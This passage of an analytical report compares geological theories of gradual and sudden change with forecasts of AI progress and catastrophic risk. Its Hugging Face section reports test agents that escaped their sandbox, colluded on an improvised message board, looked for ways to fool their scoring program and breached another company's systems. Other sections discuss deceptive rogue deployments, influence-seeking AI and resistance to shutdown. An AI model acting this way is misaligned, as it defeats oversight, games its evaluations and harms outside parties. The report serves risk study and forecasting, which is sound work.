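In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) divide AI history since 1943 into five eras, three of them named after geological eras, and claim that long periods of stasis alternate with rapid transitions. The "Paleozoic" of rule-based programs lasts from 1956 to 1986, and the "Mesozoic" of statistical methods ends in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The present era begins in 2017 with the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. Three events divide it into four epochs: GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022, and OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024.

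Baciak and colleagues propose a test for a transition. If pᵢ is the share of all AI use that goes to system i, the *entropy* of the market is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is high when use is spread over many systems and low when one dominates. Under their test, a transition occurs when H rises faster than some critical rate. But they give no value for that rate and leave the measurements to future work. They say that ChatGPT's launch dramatically exceeded the rate, but they don't calculate H before or after the launch.

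The test would also miss an obvious kind of revolution, in which one system displaces nearly all the others. If ten systems each have a tenth of the market, H is 2.3. If a new version of one of them then takes 91 percent and leaves 1 percent for each of the others, H falls to 0.5. The test would count this as no transition because entropy went down.

So the boundaries did not come from the test, and they look chosen after the fact. They aren't fully consistent either. Baciak and colleagues also count January 2025 as a transition, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap reasoning model and American technology shares fell sharply, but no epoch in their list begins then. The events also differ in kind. The transformer was a technical idea, ChatGPT brought an existing kind of model to the public, and DeepSeek's model changed beliefs about cost. With so many kinds of event to choose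 from, a historian can find a turning point in almost any year. AI Impacts found that AlexNet, which ends one of the eras, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend.

Baciak and colleagues cite the April 2024 break in Epoch AI's index as independent support for punctuated equilibrium. The break is evidence that the rate of progress changed, but punctuated equilibrium also requires stasis. The index was already rising by about eight points a year before the break, and it rose nearly twice as fast afterward. The closest thing to stasis is the year after March 2023, when GPT-4 kept the top score for longer than any model since (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), but one year is weak evidence of an equilibrium.

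Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves is the closest AI equivalent of Gene Hunt's test on fossil lineages. Baciak and colleagues could test their own theory in a similar way by fixing a value for the critical rate now and waiting to see whether it identifies the next transition.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The speed-up of 2024 coincided with a new kind of training. In 2026, researchers began to find evidence of another speed-up, due at least partly to research feedback. Sarma and colleagues consider this feedback the leading indicator most relevant to possible discontinuities, and note that AI companies are best placed to track it.

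The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR's staff work inside the company from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

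The estimate is uncertain, since other reasonable choices in the analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Most of the evidence again involves tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check much of the rest because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

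Whether AI progress looks like a jump depends partly on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single step up at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. With the internal models included, the data no longer fit that reading, and the pace itself has risen. Lyell similarly explained sudden breaks between fossils by missing strata, but the models missing from the public record still exist, and only the company and its invited visitors can see them.

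Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

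Even so, AI can write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research much. If writing code takes a quarter of the time on a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 77.5 percent as long, so work goes only about 1.3 times as fast. If writing code took no time, work would go 1.33 times as fast. Researchers spend the rest of the time choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and deciding what the results mean.

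Models seem weaker at this remaining work than at programming, as METR's evaluation-design task and a test at Epoch AI both suggest. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Employees at Epoch AI or METR have to work out which results are worth having, while tests with checkable answers give the model its goal. Models may therefore speed up the search for a better training method well before they can decide what a laboratory should work on.

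METR's report has led many people to expect faster progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal automation figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks events are running several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid take-off. These forecasts rely on data from one company, so they support each other less than it might appear.

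Naam compares the same scenario with AI's work inside companies and gets the opposite result. At 80 percent success, the horizon in *AI 2027* is 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Both comparisons could be right, because models may improve quickly on well-specified tasks while failing at long, messy ones. The kind of task that limits AI research would then determine which forecast does better.

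Anthropic's figures suggest that the pace has changed once, and the forecasts also depend on whether it will keep changing. If a laboratory settles at twice its old pace, the next five years will bring as much progress as ten years at the old pace. If its pace is twice the old one in the first year and then doubles every year, they will bring as much as 62 years. At the end of the first year, the two cases look identical. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to a further rise in pace over the coming year, which favours the second case, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too.

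## Whether harm builds up or strikes suddenly, 2018–2026

Even a perfect forecast of AI capability would leave open how the harm arrives. Earlier technologies provide a real case of each combination:

| | The harm built up | The harm struck suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability grew smoothly | Engines and power stations improved over two centuries, and their carbon dioxide slowly warmed the planet | Trading computers got steadily faster, and on 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour |
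| Capability jumped | After the first nuclear test in 1945, hundreds more tests slowly added fallout to the air | Three weeks after the first test, an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima |

Nuclear weapons appear twice because one invention can do harm in more than one way. The same may be true of AI, so someone who expects it to do slow harm can also think it could do sudden harm.

### Thresholds and faults

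Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In an online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they accept that AI progress looks smooth on some measures, including METR's time horizon, but they don't find this comforting. They return to Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear chain reaction. Adding a little more uranium moves the neutron multiplication factor k (the number of further fissions each fission causes) smoothly from just below one to just above it. Individual fissions happen as before, but the reaction now grows instead of dying out.

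If each fission causes k more on average, and k is below the threshold of 1, a single fission leads on average to 1 + k + k² + … fissions in all, which equals 1/(1 − k). The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999, and it has no limit when k is 1. Nuclear engineers plot one divided by the total, which equals 1 − k, and extend the line to zero to predict when a reactor will go critical.

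AI researchers still have no such line to extend, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how far away a threshold is. As evidence that one exists, they again compare humans with chimpanzees. The human brain grew gradually to only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. AI models grow much faster than brains did. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4, which came out about four years later, 1.8 trillion. At that average rate, models become three or four times as large in seven to nine months.

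The same figures are also evidence against a threshold that depends on size alone. Growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 amounts to five or six enlargements of that kind, and none of them set one model apart from the rest as humans are set apart from other apes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI may lack some other ability, such as long-term memory, and that progress could speed up abruptly once a laboratory adds it. They think superintelligent AI would kill everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly, and they treat the possibility of a threshold mainly as a reason to act early.

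A geological fault can also turn steady change into sudden harm. Movement deep in the Earth drags the two sides of a fault past each other by a few centimetres a year, but friction can lock them together nearer the surface, so the rock on either side bends. If the movement is 3 centimetres a year and the fault stays locked for 150 years, the locked section falls 4.5 metres behind. When the friction gives way, the two sides can slip that distance in under a minute.

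Geologists can precisely measure how strain builds up on a fault, but they can't measure how much the fault will bear. Near Parkfield in California, earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck every 22 years on average since 1857, most recently in 1966. In 1985 the US Geological Survey predicted another by 1993, but it came in 2004. AI forecasters are in a similar position, since they can track capabilities but can't tell at what point those would cause a disaster. AI is more worrying in one respect, because an earthquake releases much of the strain that caused it, whereas an AI disaster could leave the dangerous capability in place.

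The main objection to these arguments is that defences will improve along with the danger. *Why They Disagree* analyses a version that the AI researcher Yann LeCun gave on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun expects that an AI that tries to manipulate people will have to get past their own AI assistants, which will be at least as smart and will work like spam filters. He also thinks that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that countermeasures have always followed new technology. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on the same podcast that people can recover from a failure of computer security but would get no second chance after an existential one.

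In the historical cases LeCun cites, people survived the first attack and learned from it. These cases are good evidence about harms that come in all sizes, such as spam, but weak evidence about a harm that is absent below a threshold and total above it. Yampolskiy has to show that the first serious failure would be total. They also disagree about how fast AI capability will arrive, and either could be right about the speed but wrong about whether people could recover.

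### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. The first, *decisive* risk, is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It stops people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips, and takes over the resources they need to live. If such an AI went from harmless to unstoppable within days, both its capabilities and the harm would arrive suddenly.

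An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, when AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

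In this scenario, weakness builds up gradually, but most of the harm still arrives quickly. If a society can absorb 100 units of damage at once, and slow erosion reduces that capacity by 4 units a year, a cyberattack that does 40 units of damage is survivable for the first fifteen years and ruinous from the sixteenth. An investigator who studied only the attack would find nothing unusual about it.

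Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. Countries recovered, partly because their connections also helped them share vaccines and knowledge.

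She also answers the objection that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions would combine. She thinks this complexity is realistic and a reason to look for early signs that society is becoming fragile. But she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and what signs would precede them. Until someone answers those questions, the theory will be easier to use for explaining a collapse afterwards than for predicting one.

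### Christiano's slow failure and sudden collapse

Christiano had argued in 2018 that powerful AI would arrive gradually. In March 2019 he published *What failure looks like*, which describes a gradual arrival that still ends badly. It starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them. Christiano predicts that AI that learns by trial and error will become extremely good at improving whatever people measure, so the measurements will reflect what people want less and less. Companies will report profits that come increasingly from manipulation, and citizens will feel safe because they don't hear about the failures of law enforcement.

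In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people correct the measures for a while. Eventually this becomes too complicated for them, and they need AI to do it, but that AI also pursues something measurable. Christiano thinks there may be no particular moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really are getting richer for some time, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

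The slow failure may then end in a sudden one. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that seeks influence will perform well because that is how it gains more. Tests that reward good behaviour therefore can't easily distinguish it from an AI that does what people want. In time, society may depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano expects the sudden failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, putting others into situations they were never trained for. Those would fail too, and the systems that seek influence would no longer have a reason to behave well.

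He also gives a reason people might have little warning. They may put off expensive precautions until a clear "warning shot" convinces them. But if they are good at stopping small failures, medium-sized ones may never happen, and the next failure after the small ones could be too large to survive.

In the discussion under the post, Rohin Shah objected that more capable AI should also help people reason better, which might largely solve the measurement problem. Christiano's essay contains a partial reply, that people must check this help and will find it easier to check whether advice is persuasive than whether it is true. This seems right for questions that will have no clear answer for decades, but Shah's hope is reasonable where people can test the advice soon. Richard Ngo raised a separate doubt about the collapse. He argued that the AIs with the most influence would also have the most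 to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police the others.

Christiano added in the same discussion that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker. He guessed that a robot takeover might follow within about a year of things going wrong. People might therefore not have decades to notice a slow loss of control.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, go further than Christiano by leaving influence-seeking AIs out of the argument. Their argument also needs no jump in capability or coordinated plan by machines. It starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions can't function without human work. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending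 accounts for about 70 percent. Governments that rely on income tax also need citizens who can earn money.

If AI does the work more cheaply, these institutions no longer need people, and a company that insists on human decisions loses business to competitors that don't. A state that can tax AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI-made culture and propaganda may make it harder for people to organise. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend that money on influencing politicians and public opinion.

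Rising incomes could hide people's loss of economic power. Suppose an economy grows by 10 percent a year for thirty years while labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 6 percent. Output is then about 17 times as large, and workers' total pay has risen by about 75 percent, even though workers now have very little economic power. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford what they need to survive.

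Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice the harm building up and still fail to stop it, because the usual remedies would fail together. For example, people might try to use the state to protect their economic power while companies used their growing wealth to influence the state.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it, especially organised resistance. Kasirzadeh's scenario has riots, but they only add to the chaos. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička expects skilled professionals who lose their jobs to organise better than the machine-breakers did. He adds that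 Kulveit and colleagues simply assume that security forces with AI will contain any revolt.

His examples give him only weak support. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as he acknowledges, and the writers had power because the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that need for human work to disappear, so resistance is most likely to succeed early, before most people have seen much harm. Jedlička's criticism is still a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. He also thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social conflict, which would be another way for steady progress to cause abrupt harm.

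### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents began escaping their isolated test environment on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the break-in the next day.

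OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete in the intended way and were looking for clues about how to fool the program that scored them. They understood that the attack was out of bounds.

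These findings have limits. There was so much evidence that the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. Some copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

More than 50 agents were using the message board within a few hours of the first message, and over 90 percent of the 533 active during the attack quickly joined in. But the numbers grew partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so they don't show that the board would have kept growing by itself like a chain reaction. The agents' readiness to join is some evidence against Ngo's suggestion that AIs would police one another, though these agents had no lasting influence to protect.

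Forecasters had given a general warning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR expected these to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do. The July agents behaved this way. However, METR had also found that agents were weaker at strategy and stealth, and nobody could have predicted the month or the target from its findings.

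Capability trends were less informative. METR's time horizon showed that a single agent could manage longer and longer tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board achieved things together that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have done alone, and a measure of single agents would not capture that.

The most specific warnings were inside OpenAI. Agents began leaving each other notes in May, and later that month an internal team saw some of them using the message board and getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were again communicating and misusing the system, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but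 the agents found another way out the next day.

OpenAI later measured how the models' behaviour had changed during training and found that cheating and attempts to probe forbidden systems had both increased. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, but the more serious kind had risen sharply. These trends could have given warning, but OpenAI plotted them only after the break-in. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging but not a strong test, since OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what had happened.

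These events partly fit Christiano's account of warning shots. OpenAI dealt with the small failures of early July one at a time, and the tendency behind them continued. But a medium-sized failure followed, which people survived, and on 25 July OpenAI responded by stopping all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

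### Warning time and preparation

When capability grows smoothly towards a threshold, the warning time is the number of doublings left multiplied by the time each one takes. If a capability doubles every four months, a threshold at twice the present level is four months away, and one at 64 times the present level is two years away. If defences take 18 months to build, waiting is safe only when the threshold is more than about 23 times the present level. When nobody knows where the threshold is, it is sensible to start building defences while trying to find it, just as Californians strengthen buildings without knowing when the next earthquake will come.

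If capability may jump, the trend gives no warning, and people can rely only on what they have already prepared. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI projects, strict rules for developing them and emergency plans. Monitors would look for the causes of a jump, such as an unusually large project, rather than for a change in the trend.

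When harm builds up slowly after a jump, people have more time to respond, because the jump is a warning. Eighteen years passed between the first nuclear test and the 1963 treaty that ended most open-air testing. In that time, people measured the fallout and agreed on a response, but only after hundreds of tests.

Trends are most useful when both capability and harm grow slowly. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of regulators who each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. For gradual disempowerment, they could track labour's share of income or the share of important decisions that people still make. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the work similarly comes after AI has entered the economy, and involves managing its spread and making sure that people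 can still meet their needs. Each year's figures might not look alarming enough to act on, so regulators would have to decide beforehand what level requires action.

The alert of 27 June shows why that decision matters even when harm is sudden. OpenAI's monitor worked, but the staff on call still had to judge whether the activity was serious enough to stop a test. Under the company's new rules for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

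## Testing the comparison one uniformity at a time

Anyone who estimates warning time from a trend assumes that something about AI will stay the same. Lyell's critics separated four things that could stay the same in geology, and each has a counterpart in AI:

| Uniformity of | Claim about AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The same mathematics and physics apply to every AI system, past and future | True, but no help in forecasting |
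| Process | Computing power, data and better algorithms will keep explaining progress | Well supported so far, but could fail |
| Rate | Progress will stay on its present trend | False at least once already |
| State | AI has no overall direction | False |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest modern case for the second claim and offers a more careful substitute for the third. It explains what the AI laboratory Google DeepMind assumes about AI progress when it plans for severe risks. Its lead author, Rohin Shah, had earlier used a starting estimate of about 5 percent for the chance of a jump near human level.

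### Constant laws and familiar causes

A network trained in 2012 and one trained in 2026 both multiply and add numbers on chips that obey the same physics. Nobody disputes this, just as hardly anyone in the 1830s disputed that the laws of nature were constant. But the "scaling law" that relates a model's loss to its training compute is, despite its name, a pattern that researchers found by measuring models, and no accepted theory explains why it holds. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on extrapolation, includes among the things forecasters don't know the possibility that scaling laws might stop working. Shah and colleagues expect a new training technique to have its own scaling law. Someone who argues that progress must continue because scaling is a law therefore makes the mistake that Sedgwick found in Lyell, confusing the laws of matter with the results of one particular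 combination of matter.

The claim about causes has more content. Shah and colleagues assume that, for the foreseeable future, leading AI systems will come from more compute and data, learning and search to make use of them, and more efficient algorithms. They estimate that training compute for the largest models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Together, these amount to roughly an elevenfold increase each year. Shah and colleagues think both trends could continue until 2030, based on a study of electricity, chips, data and the time signals take to pass through a network, which found room for a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

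They consider two ways they could be wrong. Present methods could stop improving, which would make their safety plan less useful but also less necessary. Or a different approach could replace present methods, and they would have to start the plan over. They think a replacement is unlikely soon, because the money, equipment and trained researchers are committed to the present approach. But they also point out that as training gets more expensive, the reward for finding a cheaper approach grows. One of their examples of a different approach is copying human brains. In 2008, Hanson expected this approach to lead the field, and he was wrong within a few years, which is a reason not to assume that present methods will last much beyond 2030.

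In geology, uniformity of process holds only in part. Romano attributes this to "configurational causes", meaning that the same ingredients can produce a new process when their arrangement changes. For example, organisms and the atmosphere could not affect each other before life existed, although the chemistry was the same as now. AI research may be going through a comparable change, with the same drivers of progress in a new arrangement. People used to supply all the algorithms, but models now help write them, so this driver depends partly on the progress it causes.

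### Why the same causes can act at different speeds

*Lyell Interrupted* quotes an illustration that the biologist T. H. Huxley gave to geologists in 1869. A clock's pendulum swings evenly, but its hammer strikes only at intervals. A clockmaker could make the hammer strike at irregular times or set off a barrel of gunpowder. The explosion would be a catastrophe caused by a perfectly regular mechanism. Huxley concluded that catastrophism and uniformitarianism did not have to conflict.

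A growth model that Shah and colleagues discuss makes a similar point about AI. If A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort that goes into improving it, then

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left side is the rate at which efficiency grows. On the right, β describes how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones, λ describes how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient software lets the same chips do more research. Research effort I then rises in proportion to efficiency A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

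If λ equals β, efficiency doubles at regular intervals forever. If β is 1 and λ is 0.83, each doubling takes about 12 percent longer than the one before, and progress slows. If λ is instead 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the model then predicts infinite efficiency in under eight years, so it must stop being accurate before then.

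The three cases have the same laws and causes but differ in λ/β, the return on research. Nobody knows its value for AI. Shah and colleagues report an estimate of 0.83 for chess software, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimates for several other kinds of software are mostly above 1, but too uncertain to rule out a lower value. The model overstates the pace of progress by leaving out the computing power that experiments need, and understates it by assuming that nobody builds more chips.

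AI's record also shows the pace changing while the causes stay the same. By 2025 METR's time horizon was doubling faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly strong arguments that it might reach eight hours by August of that year, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. It reached a little over two hours, so both those who had expected a large jump and those who had expected the old pace to continue were wrong.

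### A record with a direction

No one defends the AI version of Lyell's claim that the Earth has no overall direction. AI funding has gone through cycles, including slumps in the 1970s and late 1980s that researchers call AI winters, but computers kept their abilities through them. If training compute grows fourfold each year, it increases more than 250 million times in 14 years. Shah and colleagues see no reason for progress to stop at human level. They point out that the best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. At those ratings, the program should score nearly 99 percent of the points against that person.

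The past is a less reliable guide to a system that changes in one direction. If the Earth only fluctuated around an average, a long enough record would eventually include every condition it could be in. The record of AI includes no period in which AI did most AI research. People did nearly all of it from 2012 to 2024, so even a forecaster with perfect data from those years would have to argue that the same pattern would hold if AI did most of it.

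### Continuity relative to inputs

Shah and colleagues assume *approximate continuity*, which means that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They do not assume a smooth or steady rise over calendar time, because they think AI could greatly speed up its own development. If AI researchers did a year's work in a week, capability would seem to jump when graphed against the date, but not when graphed against research effort.

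The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a numerical example of such a case. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate coding, to 1, where it surpasses the best human experts in every field of science. Computing power doubles every six months. Research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. Better AI also makes research more productive, so that at level 1 the same computing power produces results ten times as fast as at level 0. At full speed, capability takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and about three more to reach 1.

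The second half of the progress takes only a sixth of the total calendar time. If research gets a constant share of the computing power, the second half uses about a third of all the computing power spent on research. It takes exactly half of the total research effort, including the AI's rising productivity, because the model equates progress with that effort.

So whether progress looks smooth depends on which input one measures, and the work of AI researchers is the hardest to measure. If a model turns out far better than expected, defenders of continuity can explain this away by saying that more research effort must have gone into it than the records show. Lyell explained sharp breaks in the fossil record the same way, by assuming that long periods had gone unrecorded. Continuity is testable only if laboratories record their inputs, including AI labour, before they see the results.

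Continuity also doesn't guarantee enough time to react. Shah and colleagues reply that AI would speed up safety research too, so more preparation would fit into a short period. That is reasonable to hope for experiments and monitoring software, but less convincing for a new law or a secure building, which take months or years however quickly AI can think.

Their plan allows for sudden improvements if they are *not too large*, meaning that a model doesn't go in one step from failing at a task to doing it reliably. They argue that the worst harms require complex plans, which an unreliable model can't complete. A model that gets each step right half the time, for instance, will complete a ten-step plan about once in a thousand attempts. The jumps must also be *not too frequent*, so that a laboratory can mount an emergency effort after each one, and *not too general*, because a model that suddenly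 gains one skill will usually lack others it would need to do serious harm.

These tolerances are reasonable for an attack that gets only one attempt, but they are less reassuring when failures have no consequences, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can run thousands of copies.

### DeepMind's evidence and its answer on thresholds

Shah and colleagues begin with a general argument that progress should be smooth in a field where thousands of people work, because the work divides into many smaller problems. If all of them need solving, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If success on one can make up for failure on another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so a single surprise changes it little. They support this argument with AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare.

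Their direct evidence comes from tests of language models. One study they cite, Owen (2024), predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. In another, Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. The second result is impressive, but an error of 20 points, as in the first, could be the difference between a model that usually fails and one that usually succeeds.

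Performance on a single task is harder to predict than average performance across tasks. Shah and colleagues searched the research on emergent abilities for cases where a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step, and found only a few. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 did so on a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. In both cases compute grew roughly tenfold or more, so smaller steps might have revealed a gradual rise.

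They also describe two weaknesses in this evidence. First, researchers often find a smooth measure of an ability only after the ordinary score has jumped, so the smooth measure might not have helped anyone forecast the jump. Second, most studies change a model's size while keeping everything around it fixed. If someone outside the laboratory discovers a much better way to prompt a released model or connect it to tools, millions of users could suddenly gain abilities nobody has tested for safety.

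Shah and colleagues consider threshold effects the best argument for a future jump. A model might, for example, become able to reason coherently for long enough that many new abilities appear at once. They give two replies. First, other technologies also have thresholds but rarely make large jumps, so crossing one probably doesn't matter much. Second, with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, average performance rises smoothly as models grow. The apparent threshold, below which the technique doesn't help, is just the size at which it overtakes the ordinary method.

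To illustrate the second answer, suppose the ordinary method scores 30 percent at every size, while the new one scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent at five increasing sizes. The best available score is then 30, 30, 30, 40 and 50 percent, so it starts to rise at the fourth size without jumping.

The second answer is strong where it applies. The first is weaker, because the record of other technologies can't test Yudkowsky's claim about an AI that improves its own design. The evidence seems good enough to expect no large jump from training somewhat bigger models with current methods, but it is much weaker for the period when AI first does most of the research.

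### Twenty generations without a large jump

Whewell doubted that people had watched the Earth long enough to know the average strength of the forces that shape it. The same doubt applies to AI models. Suppose a forecaster has seen 20 generations of models without a large jump, and that each new generation has the same chance, p, of producing one. The chance of seeing no jump in 20 generations is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 14 percent:

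1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record rules out only values of p above about 14 percent. If p were 14 percent, the odds of a jump within the next five generations would be slightly better than even. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the forecaster would need about 300 generations without a jump.

The 14 percent is a limit on p, not an estimate of it. If every value of p is treated as equally likely at the start, then after 20 generations without a jump, the chance of a jump in the next generation is 1 in 22, or about 4.5 percent. But that is an average over many possible values of p, and the right one can't be determined from the record.

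The calculation treats the generations as independent, but successive models share methods, data and engineers, so 20 of them may provide much less evidence than 20 independent trials. If they provide only as much evidence as five, the limit rises to 45 percent. It also matters whether the models come from one laboratory or several, since laboratories copy one another.

The calculation also assumes that p stays constant. Christiano's view implies that p should fall as the field grows and researchers use up the easy discoveries, while Yudkowsky's implies that it should rise near human level. If Yudkowsky is right, 20 quiet generations below that level are weak evidence about the next one.

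Sometimes even a very long record doesn't give a stable average. Schumer and Jerolmack (2009), in *Real and apparent changes in sediment deposition rates through time*, show how this can happen with the pauses between deposits of sediment. If a pause ten times as long is no more than ten times as rare, the average pause never settles down, because geologists who keep measuring will eventually find one long enough to change the average substantially. In nature, pauses usually have a maximum length, because no basin lasts forever. Nobody knows whether the sizes of advances in AI follow a similar pattern, or what would limit them. If they do follow one, the average advance over 20 generations could be a poor guide to the next 20, even if the generations were independent and p never changed.

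### How often one looks

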